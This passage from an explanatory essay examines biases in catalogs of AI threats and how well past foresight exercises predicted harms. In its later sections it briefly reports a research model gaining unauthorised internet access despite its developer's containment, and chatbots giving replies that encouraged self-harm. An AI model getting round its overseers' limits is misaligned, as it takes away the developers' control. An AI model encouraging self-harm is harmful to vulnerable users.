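Pachur's result should only partly reassure catalog-makers, because a database that takes its entries from news reports inherits the bias in coverage even if every reader and editor has perfect judgement. People may also find it harder to correct for news coverage of AI than for news coverage of disease. Most adults know someone who has had cancer, but nobody knows anyone who has lived through an AI-assisted pandemic, so people have to estimate that threat from something other than the experience of those they know.

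### Vivid events and vivid writing

An event, such as a tornado, can be vivid, and so can a description of it. Psychologists have often tested vivid descriptions by giving people the same information in a dull or a lively form, for example with or without pictures. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little support for a general effect of lively presentation on people's judgements, though many had expected a large one.

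A later meta-analysis of many experiments, by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola, was more favourable and found that vivid messages were somewhat more persuasive on average. But persuasion is different from judging frequency. A moving story about one fraud victim might convince someone that banks should do more without changing their estimate of how many frauds there are.

Repetition may do more than good writing to give a catalog entry too much weight. In the 1978 study, how often the local paper reported a cause of death was the best single predictor of whether students overestimated it relative to equally common causes. Readers might easily recall deepfake fraud because they have seen 50 short, dull reports about it, rather than one gripping one. But the study can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of drama, because newspapers mostly repeat dramatic kinds of story.

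### Why a detailed scenario feels likelier

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though extra detail can never raise its probability. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Psychologists call this error the **conjunction fallacy**. Some people may have understood "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer would be sensible.

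The same thing can happen with threats. Compare these two:

- An AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a large city in the next five years.
- A criminal gang uses an AI tool to break into an electricity company through a contractor's laptop, demands a ransom, and blacks out a large city in the next five years when the company refuses to pay.

The second scenario is only one of the ways the first could happen, but it may feel more likely because it gives a motive and a method, and each step seems to lead naturally to the next. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. If the first scenario has a 4% chance and a quarter of such blackouts would follow the second scenario's plot, the second has a 1% chance. Each uncertain step lowers the probability further, so a scenario with five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from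 the ones before, has only a 33% chance of happening.

Detail can still be informative. Someone who had never thought about contractors' laptops might reasonably raise their estimate of a blackout after reading the second scenario. It would be a mistake to raise it for that story but not for blackouts in general, or to dismiss blackouts because each story about them is unlikely. Ten separate routes with a 0.5% chance each add up to a 5% chance of a blackout, provided that no two can happen together.

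Catalogs often list broad and narrow threats side by side, which makes the conjunction fallacy more likely. A panel could easily rate "AI-assisted ransom attack on an electricity grid" as more probable than "cyberattacks on infrastructure", even though the first is an example of the second. An organiser who only sorted the ratings might not notice the mistake. Professional forecasters have made the same kind of error in scenario exercises.

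### The car that won't start

With a conjunction, people give too much weight to a detail they can see. The opposite problem is giving too little weight to something the list leaves out. Engineers often describe possible failures with a fault tree, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), describe as a way of organising "things that could go wrong" into categories. The three researchers used one to test whether people notice when a large part of a list is missing:

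1. **Draw the full tree.** It gave six main reasons why a car might not start: problems with the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system or other parts of the engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh branch was for "all other problems".
2. **Remove some branches.** One group of students saw the full tree. A second saw it without the starting system, ignition system and mischief, and a third without the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. Both shorter trees kept the branch for all other problems.
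3. **Ask for estimates.** The students imagined 100 occasions when a car had failed to start and divided them among the branches they could see. The instructions told them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.
4. **Check the last branch.** Students who understood what was missing should have moved all the failures from the deleted branches into "all other problems".

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under the starting system, ignition system and mischief. When those three branches were missing, the share for "all other problems" should have risen sixfold, to 46.8%. It only doubled, according to Slovic and colleagues, who described what was out of sight as "effectively out of mind". Students added the rest of the missing share, roughly 30 of the 39 percentage points, to the causes they could still see.

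A second study repeated this result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower total probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore make the overall danger seem smaller, as well as giving too much weight to the threats it includes.

Professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience took the same test and were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They certainly knew that cars have ignition systems and could have named the missing causes if asked, but the diagram didn't prompt them to. An AI expert rating a list of risks may similarly know of an important threat that isn't on it and never think of it while filling in the form.

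But the effect depends on how the question is asked. People in the car study divided a fixed total, so any failures they didn't assign to "all other problems" had to go to a named branch. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study rated the severity of each AI risk separately, so leaving a risk out wouldn't automatically raise the other ratings. They also chose their top three concerns from the 24 risks on the list. That task was closer to the one in the car study, because an expert whose main concern wasn't listed had to choose something else.

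### Three explanations for the missing branches

The result doesn't show *why* people put too little in the last branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations:

- **Availability.** People don't think of the missing causes because nothing on the page reminds them.
- **Ambiguity.** The boundaries between branches are unclear, so people fit the missing causes into the remaining ones. Someone might count a faulty ignition as an "other engine problem", for instance.
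- **Credibility.** People trust that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so they assume that anything left out must be rare.

Russo and Kolzow tried to separate these explanations by varying how believable the story behind the fault tree was. They also recorded separately which causes of a fault people came up with, to isolate availability.

The credibility explanation would make people's answers fairly reasonable. The original instructions described the remaining branches as the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, and someone who provides a list of major causes usually hasn't deleted three of the biggest. A reader who put little in the last branch may have been misled by the researchers rather than failing to think.

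If availability explains why people overlook gaps in a threat catalog, readers who spend ten minutes thinking of other threats should give better estimates. If credibility is the cause, readers may be less likely to notice gaps in a catalog from a famous university or a government than in one from an unknown blogger, because they have more reason to assume it is complete. If ambiguity is the cause, readers still count some of the missing threats but under the wrong headings, so their total may be about right even though the shares are wrong.

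### Splitting a threat makes it seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argue that people judge the probability of a *description* rather than of the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of "support", meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for one possibility and *s*(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is:

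*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Splitting a description into parts, which the theory calls "unpacking", usually increases its support because the parts remind people of cases they had overlooked. Suppose someone is guessing whether the next serious AI incident at a bank will be a crime. If "crime" has a support of 3 and "something other than crime" has 7, the judged probability of crime is 30%. If we replace "crime" with "fraud, hacking or extortion", and these have supports of 2, 2 and 1, the support for crime rises from 3 to 5. The judged probability becomes 5/12, or about 42%, even though the event is the same. Splitting the alternative instead would push the judged probability of crime below 30%.

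According to *Support Theory*, experiments confirm both effects. They also show that when people judge more than two possibilities separately, the probabilities they give tend to add up to more than 100%. The effect is stronger when people judge the probability of a single event than when they judge how often something happens. So it may help to ask a panel how many banks out of 100 will suffer an AI-assisted fraud, rather than how likely a particular bank is to suffer one.

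Support theory also fits the car experiment. "All other problems" is a single vague description, so it gets little support, while the same problems get much more when each has its own branch. Neither version is necessarily right, because people may overlook real dangers in a broad category and exaggerate them when each is listed.

Splitting a threat into several catalog entries can therefore raise its weight in two ways. The threat takes up more of the list, as toxic content does in the MIT repository, and readers may also think it is more likely. A diffuse harm such as loss of skills often gets a single broad entry, so it takes up less of the list and may seem less likely. Someone could split it just as finely, into doctors who stop checking scans, programmers who can't find their own bugs and students who never learn to write an essay. It would then probably seem more likely, even though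 the threat itself would be the same.

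## Which threats foresight exercises have missed

A foresight exercise is an organised attempt to identify future threats. It may be a horizon scan, an expert panel, a scenario workshop or a government's national risk assessment. Governments and companies make plans from the lists these exercises produce, so omissions can do damage. Checking old lists against later events is the most direct way to find out what they tend to miss.

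### How to score an exercise

The simplest score compares what was on the list with what happened.

| | It happened | It didn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Not listed** | Miss | Correct omission |

Nobody can count the correct omissions, because there is no limit to the threats that were never listed and never happened. That leaves two useful ratios, which are the share of listed threats that happened and, among the threats that happened, the share that had been listed.

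Suppose a panel lists 20 threats. Within ten years, eight of them happen, and so do 12 that it didn't list. So 40% of the list came true, and the list contained 40% of what happened. If the panel had added 80 entries, including six of the 12 it missed, only 14% of its list would have come true, but the list would have contained 70% of what happened. For a threat catalog the longer list may well be better, since an unnecessary check usually does less harm than a disaster nobody prepared for.

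Many real cases don't fit neatly into the table. A list can include a threat in the *wrong form*, by misjudging how the harm happens or whom it affects. It can also describe a threat correctly but give it the *wrong priority*. Both kinds of case could count as hits or misses depending on how strict the scorer is, so it is better to record them separately.

A forecast can be sound even if the threat hasn't appeared. Its deadline may not have passed, people may have heeded the warning, or the threat may have been unlikely, as the forecasters said. If a panel gives ten independent threats a 10% chance each and one of them happens, the result matches its forecast, even though nine entries look like false alarms. Most threat lists give no probabilities, so nobody can check them this way.

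Scorers also know how things turned out, which makes it hard for them to judge what was foreseeable, a problem called **hindsight bias**. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated it in 1975 with students who had estimated the chances of possible outcomes before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things they believed had happened.

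Vague wording makes the problem worse because it can match almost anything. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the United Kingdom's handling of Covid-19, gives an example from the Welsh Government's corporate risk register. In 2014 the register named pandemic influenza as one of the hazards facing Wales, but by 2019 it covered every kind of civil emergency with the term "disruption event". A scorer could count Covid-19, a flood or a strike as a hit for that entry, but the entry wouldn't have helped anyone to order masks.

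The organisers of an annual scan of threats to wildlife reached a similar view from experience. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist, 2019) reports that their most successful issues were often specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Specific entries are also easier to score. A fair rule is to count a hit only if the list describes roughly how the harm would happen and who would suffer it.

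### The pandemic the UK prepared for

In 2019, many people in the UK and abroad believed that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Its national risk assessment listed pandemic influenza and, separately, outbreaks of other new infectious diseases, so it would score well on coverage alone. Hallett nevertheless concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The assessment described each risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a challenging but plausible version of the event. These were the two scenarios for infectious disease in 2019:

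| | Pandemic influenza | Other emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of control measures | Left out of the scenario | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times the assessment's figure for an emerging disease and roughly a quarter of its figure for influenza. Covid-19 was an emerging disease, but its death toll was much closer to the influenza figure, and the assessment had no scenario for that combination.

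Planners' assumptions about controlling the spread of disease made this gap more damaging. They expected an influenza pandemic to make huge numbers of people ill, and gave little thought to stopping it from spreading. They did expect contact tracing to stop an outbreak of an emerging disease, but one of only about 2,000 cases. As a result, the UK had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand to the scale of a pandemic. It also hadn't assessed what a lockdown would do to the economy, which shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

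The figure of 200 deaths came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease. In 2013 an expert committee advised that an outbreak of this kind was likely, but warned that it couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Later assessments kept the estimate, but the warning had little influence, perhaps because a number is easier to put in a table of risks than an unknown.

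Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments also repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but received only interim plans belonging to individual health agencies, and Hallett doubts that a national plan ever existed. Anyone who had read only the risk assessments would have thought the threat had been dealt with.

Hallett rejects the claim, which some officials made to the inquiry, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", a catastrophe beyond reasonable anticipation. An inquiry that starts after a disaster is exposed to hindsight bias, but much of the evidence on her side was written before 2020. SARS and a related disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome, had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. A 2010 review of the response to swine flu raised the concern that people would read a worst-case scenario as a prediction. In 2013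 the government's chief scientific adviser told the prime minister that the risk assessment had only a variable influence on decisions about prevention. His successor complained in July 2019 that it didn't capture connections between risks well enough.

Officials had limited options. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessment, said it didn't have the capacity to write several scenarios for each type of pandemic. Most experts also considered influenza the greatest pandemic risk, and Hallett says it still is. It was therefore reasonable to give influenza a lot of weight, but officials were wrong to treat it as representative of every other pandemic.

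Hallett recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios and giving less weight to how likely each one is. That makes sense for a government that had treated one scenario as representative, but it isn't enough on its own, because a planner with limited money still has to choose among many conceivable catastrophes. The UK government says it has since strengthened the national risk assessment and asked outsiders to challenge it more.

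### A conservation scan, ten years on

Unlike the pandemic case, the conservation scan provides a count. It began after biofuel policies had drawbacks that conservationists hadn't foreseen. In 2009 its participants chose 15 little-known issues that might have large effects on the world's wildlife. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) looked at how each issue had since developed in the scientific literature and the news.

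| Outcome after ten years | Issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread importance and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Not emerged | 3 |

The five most important issues included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. The scan was right about 11 of its 15 issues (73%) if moderate effects count as a hit, and about five (33%) if only widespread effects do. Both results are respectable, because the participants chose the issues partly for being little known.

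But organisers of the original scan were marking their own work, and they measured an issue's prominence partly by how much people wrote about it. The list was supposed to increase that attention. In British Ecological Society's *Horizon Scanning Reveals Issues of Conservation Concern for 2010*, its stated aim is to stimulate discussion of speculative or little-known issues. Sutherland and colleagues found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the 15 issues, and more involved in them, by the time of the review. Some of that may have been the scan's own doing. (It obviously didn't put the plastic in the sea.)

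Like the scoring of predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, the review has no figure for misses. It follows only the 15 issues that participants chose, not the important ones they left out. Nobody can score the list's priorities either, because the organisers didn't rank the issues.

### When imagining a future makes it seem likelier

Scenario workshops are a popular remedy for narrow thinking, and the UK case suggests why, but they can damage judgement in another way. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes exercises in which political experts worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future. One set concerned the possibility that Quebec would secede from Canada.

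After imagining possible futures in detail, the experts gave many of them higher probabilities, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory. But imagining futures in detail inflated the foxes' probabilities more, apparently because they could see something plausible in every story.

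If an expert's probabilities add up to more than 100% after a scenario exercise, scaling them down doesn't repair the judgement. Suppose an expert starts by giving a country a 70% chance of staying as it is, a 20% chance of major reform and a 10% chance of breaking up. After a day of working through scenarios, the expert gives 65%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 135%. Scaling these down to total 100% gives about 48%, 30% and 22%. The estimated chance of a break-up has more than doubled, although the expert has learned nothing new about the country.

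This matches what support theory predicts. It also suggests that scenario exercises can improve a catalog's coverage, as stories did for Zhao and colleagues' participants, but make its weighting of threats less accurate.

### Two lists of AI threats

Two well-known lists of AI threats are now old enough to check against events. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) followed a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covered threats up to five years ahead. The other list came from a two-day workshop that researchers at University College London (UCL) organised in February 2019 with the university's centre for future crime. The 31 participants rated threats up to 15 years ahead, and the organisers sorted these into 18 categories and published the results in 2020.

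Brundage and colleagues say that their scenarios aren't definitive forecasts and that they haven't foreseen every malicious use people will invent, so it would be unfair to fault them for every scenario that didn't come true. Any catalog can still be judged by whether it included the threats that later became important, and how it described them.

| Threat | 2018 list | 2019 workshop |
|---|---|---|
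| Voice-clone fraud | Hit | Hit, in the top-ranked category |
| AI-assisted hacking | Hit | Hit, probably ranked too low |
| Election disinformation | Listed, form partly wrong | Listed, form partly wrong |
| Sexual deepfakes | Mentioned, but for a different harm | Miss |
| Chatbot dependence and self-harm | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

All five threats are in the table because they later became prominent, so it can reveal misses but not false alarms. The 2018 list contains scenarios that didn't happen within the five years it covered. In one, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot, and in another, self-updating ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices. It is too early to say whether the 2019 workshop raised false alarms, because the 15 years it covered run until 2034.

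**Voice-clone fraud** is the clearest forecasting success. Brundage and colleagues expected computers to imitate individual voices well enough for impersonation, and thought chatbots might eventually pose as another person on a video call. The UCL workshop ranked audio and video impersonation above every other crime it considered. Its examples included a criminal who poses as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents.

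That is close to what happened, in both the method and the victims. The workshop did expect criminals after money to find individuals easier to fool than institutions. This may be true on the whole, but the victim of the $25 million video-call fraud was a company. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025) describes criminal use of AI as still early but accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams.

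**Sexual deepfakes** are a more troubling case because people on Reddit were already using AI to put others' faces into pornographic videos while Brundage and colleagues were finishing their report. The report mentions these videos near the end of its chapter on political security, as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, but doesn't discuss how they might harm the people whose faces were used.

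The 18 categories from the UCL workshop don't include sexual images made without consent at all. The nearest is large-scale blackmail, which could involve faked evidence. The workshop's scoring method suggests that sexual deepfakes would have ranked low even if someone had proposed them. Teams placed each crime on a scale from −3 to +3 for harm, profit to the criminal, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers averaged and standardised these ratings, then combined them:

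*severity* = the smaller of (*achievability* + *difficulty of defeat*) and (*harm* + *profit*)

A hypothetical crime might be rated easy to commit (+1.5), hard to stop (+1), low in harm (−1) and average in profit (0). The first two ratings add up to 2.5 and the last two to −1, so its severity is −1, the lower of the two sums. Even if the crime becomes easier to commit, its severity can't rise above −1 unless raters raise their ratings for harm or profit.

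The workshop rated AI-assisted stalking low for harm. The organisers explained that stalking can be extremely damaging, but that it focuses on one person and cannot meaningfully operate at scale. They overlooked that a crime can also grow when many people each use a cheap tool to target one person, which is how sexual deepfakes spread.

The mix of participants may also have mattered. There were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and government, and 7 from the private sector. None came from a charity that works with victims of stalking or sexual abuse. Someone from such a charity might have questioned the low rating for harm.

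The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) described the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but reported that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remained limited. Sexual deepfakes therefore clearly belong in a catalog, though how much weight they should have is not yet known.

**Chatbot dependence and self-harm** were on neither list. Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which someone uses or compromises AI to undermine another party's security. They explicitly excluded unintended harm, mass unemployment and competition between developers, but called the indirect and system-wide threats "real, important, and urgent". The UCL workshop was about crime, though participants could include acts that weren't yet illegal.

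The 2018 list deliberately left out harms that involve no attacker, so omitting dependence on chatbots wasn't a failure of foresight, but the list came close to predicting it. It said that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations, and described a criminal then exploiting that trust, for example by getting the victim to click on a malicious link. The later cases of dependence involved much the same mechanism, but they didn't fit a list organised around attackers because the user had chosen the chatbot and there was often no criminal.

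Other experts had a category for this threat before the worst cases became public. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which the MIT team later built on, covered harms from human-computer interaction. A reader of both that taxonomy and the 2018 list would have been better prepared than a reader of either alone.

### Election deepfakes

Disinformation featured prominently in both lists. Brundage and colleagues described realistic fake videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks, and personalised messages aimed at voters in swing districts. The UCL workshop put AI-written fake news among its six most worrying crimes. Its organisers admit that current events, including anxiety about electoral interference, shaped the rankings. They also cite a relevant news story that broke during the workshop to support the crime's high rating for achievability.

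The 2024 elections provided a test. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They judged whether each use was meant to deceive and estimated what similar material would have cost without AI.

Half of the cases (39) involved no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, 19 of which seemed intended to improve the campaign material rather than to mislead. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and the other 35 were political messages.

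Instead of using AI, the makers of each deceptive item could have hired an actor or a video editor for a few hundred dollars at most. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count of misinformation about the 2024 American election in which fakes made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

The cost comparison is convincing for a single video but less so for a large campaign. At $200 each, 10,000 videos for different groups of voters would cost $2 million without AI and very little with it. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that production was never the main obstacle. Someone still has to get the videos in front of people, and those most willing to believe them are often partisans who already agree. That is a good reason to doubt that cheaper fakes change many votes, but the 78 cases don't measure this.

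The database is also limited to known cases, so a deepfake that fooled everyone wouldn't be in it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing and point to another list with 133. They had also predicted that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were evaluating their own forecast. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agrees that the worst predictions for 2024 didn't come true, but argues that there is too little data to conclude that political misinformation isn't an AI problem.

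Later research supports the finding that much political AI content is openly made with AI. Drawing on interviews and other evidence from people who make this content, *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because deception carried legal and reputational risks. This explanation differs from Kapoor and Narayanan's, which emphasizes distribution and demand. If fear of lawsuits and embarrassment restrains people, deception could increase wherever those risks are low.

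The sceptics did well on the 2024 elections, but that result may not hold for later elections with more capable models. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (April 2026) reported that most state laws on political deepfakes required only disclosure and didn't restrict their use. Disclosure rules can work for campaigners who are willing to be open, but they are much less likely to stop an anonymous forger. Bengio and colleagues also report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content.

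Both lists were right to include election disinformation. Some cases closely matched their descriptions, such as the use of President Biden's cloned voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. But the lists focused on deception and gave little indication that half of the recorded uses would be of other kinds, such as open campaigning, satire and chatbot errors.

### Hacking and containment in 2026

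AI-assisted hacking, unlike the election case, suggests that dramatic forecasts about AI can be right. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only experiments by security researchers. They still predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their software.

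A company's description of its own model is weak evidence by itself, because a reputation for being dangerous can also be good publicity. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Mythos therefore supports the 2018 forecast about exploiting flaws more firmly than the one about finding them.

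The 2018 report had also suggested sharing some dangerous research only with organisations that met certain conditions. Anthropic's restricted release looks a lot like this. One of the forecasters, Dario Amodei, went on to run Anthropic, so the resemblance isn't an independent success for them. People who write threat lists sometimes end up in a position to carry out their own recommendations, though this can't give a model the ability to hack.

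The UCL workshop put AI-based cyberattacks in its middle group. Participants considered them harmful and profitable but were less certain that criminals could achieve them. The threat probably deserved a higher place in hindsight, although someone scoring the list in 2021 might have thought the middle group was about right. A restricted model is evidence of a capability, but it doesn't by itself show how much damage such models have done.

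For years, writers on loss of control have warned that an AI system might get around its developers' limits. Sceptics could reply that this had happened only in experiments designed to provoke it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described how a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access.

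Lists that included control failures, such as Scott and Yampolskiy's, covered this event. The 2018 and 2019 lists missed it because neither had an entry for an AI system that escapes its developer's controls. The event shows that containment at a leading company can fail, but not that a model with wider access would cause a catastrophe, which is a separate claim with its own evidence. In the OECD's terms, a containment failure like this is better described as a hazard than an incident, unless it caused harm.

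A catalog limited in early 2024 to threats with recorded incidents could have missed containment failures, and one limited to dramatic threats could have missed chatbot dependence.

### Which misses recur

In most of these cases, someone had listed something close to the threat but described it wrongly. The UK had one entry for an influenza pandemic and another for a small outbreak of a new disease, with nothing in between. The 2018 list treated pornographic deepfakes as a problem for political trust, and trusted chatbots as a tool for criminals. Checking only whether the topic was listed would not have revealed any of these problems.

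Scope causes many of the remaining gaps. A list of malicious uses will leave out harm without malice, and its first few pages may state this limit clearly. The omission becomes a problem when someone copies the list without the scope statement. Harms caused by the response to a threat are easy to miss for a similar reason, as the UK's failure to assess the effects of lockdown shows.

The evidence that foresight exercises undervalue harms to one person at a time is weaker, and rests mainly on how the UCL workshop treated stalking and on its omission of sexual deepfakes. Voice-clone fraud also hits individuals, yet participants ranked it first, perhaps because they could easily see how a criminal would repeat it and make money. Vividness alone explains little, since a fake nude image of a real teenager is about as vivid as a threat can be, and the workshop still left it out.

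These patterns come from very few exercises. Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the first of ten annual conservation scans, and the other nine had not yet had a ten-year review when they wrote. A public inquiry with 68 witnesses examined the UK's risk assessment because a pandemic had killed many people. An assessment that worked well, or missed something that did little damage, is unlikely to get that much scrutiny, so the best-documented cases probably make foresight look worse than it usually is.

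The AI scores above cover two lists and five threats chosen in hindsight. In a proper test, people who didn't write the list would score every entry on it, using criteria set in advance. They would also need a separate record of the harms that occurred, because harms the list missed won't appear on it. The expert forecasts that Saeri and colleagues collected in 2025 include probabilities, thresholds and an end date, which makes them easier to score than either of these lists, but that date isn't until late 2030.

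## How to estimate and reduce what a catalog leaves out

Catalog-makers can't wait until 2030 to learn what they have missed, so they have to work from the records they already have. The obvious starting point is the number of recorded incidents, which combines three quantities:

*recorded incidents* = *exposure* × *harm rate* × *chance of recording*

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, and the harm rate is the number of harms per unit of use. The chance of recording is the share of harms that pass all six filters and reach a database.

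In a hypothetical example, people use an AI tool 10 million times in a year. It causes harm once in every 100,000 uses, and a database records 5% of the harms, so there are 100 harms and five records. The next year, use doubles and growing press interest raises the share recorded to 15%, so there are 200 harms and 30 records. The number of records has risen sixfold, although each use is as dangerous as before. If the tool had become twice as safe, the number would still have tripled.

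Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing them. An analyst starts with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The best evidence is an authoritative source that measures the answer directly. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if there are none, asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The results lead to one of four labels, or to "unclassifiable" if the trends are too uncertain:

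| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The labels give a direction but don't measure how large a harm is. A harm labeled "mitigating" can be enormous, and it can still be growing if use grows faster than safety improves.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example is the number of times a year a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when people in the United States seek support about it.

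The AI Incident Database did not yield a usable answer. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, mostly because of two composite entries, the one on OpenAI's statement and another on chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. The two entries for 2024 described one person each, so the total appears to have risen at least 5,000-fold in a year.

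Mengesha and colleagues then built an estimate from other sources:

1. **Users.** From published figures on traffic and market share, they estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
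3. **Harm.** OpenAI had also published test results for successive models. The researchers took these to mean that 60% of replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the rate of harm fell by almost half and the label is "mitigating". After a rough allowance for errors, the researchers give that label a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

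That modest confidence seems right. Dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of users, so the whole improvement depends on OpenAI's test results for its own models. The researchers had to assume that its competitors, including companion apps popular with teenagers, improved at the same pace. The rate of undesirable replies is also a poor measure of injury, because most such replies may do nothing and one may contribute to a death.

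The yearly totals hide a large change within 2025. The estimates imply that harmful conversations were about as common in December 2025 as in January 2024, because chatbots had seven times as many users but gave bad replies roughly a seventh as often. Harmful conversations peaked around July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show a rise and fall within one period.

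This approach works better for self-driving cars, because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the researchers estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. Deliberate attacks were much harder to assess. The researchers couldn't classify AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce how often they try and most failures go unreported.

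### Estimating unrecorded incidents from an overlap

When two databases cover the same kind of event, their overlap gives some idea of how many events both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called **capture–recapture**, to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 120 are in both. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this explanation.) The first database contains 120 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 40%. If the second is a fair sample of everything that happened, then the first contains 40% of all incidents, and the total is 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000. In general:

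*estimated total* = (*size of first* × *size of second*) / *number in both*

Together the databases hold 400 + 300 − 120 = 580 different incidents, so about 420 are missing from both.

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to count patients, and it can change comparisons as well as totals. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data*, a 2022 paper, examines American military personnel who developed ALS, a fatal nerve disease, around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rate was 0.57 per 100,000 for those who had deployed and 0.38 for those who hadn't. After allowing for missing cases, the rates were 0.76 and 0.44. A larger share of the deployed group's cases was missing from the records, so the correction raised that group's rate from 1.5 times the other group's to 1.7 times.

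The calculation assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases almost certainly violate this assumption, because their editors and software rely on much the same news. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, and shared articles raise the overlap from 120 to 200. The estimate then drops from 1,000 to 600. The two databases together hold 500 different incidents, so an analyst would conclude that 100 are missing when 500 are.

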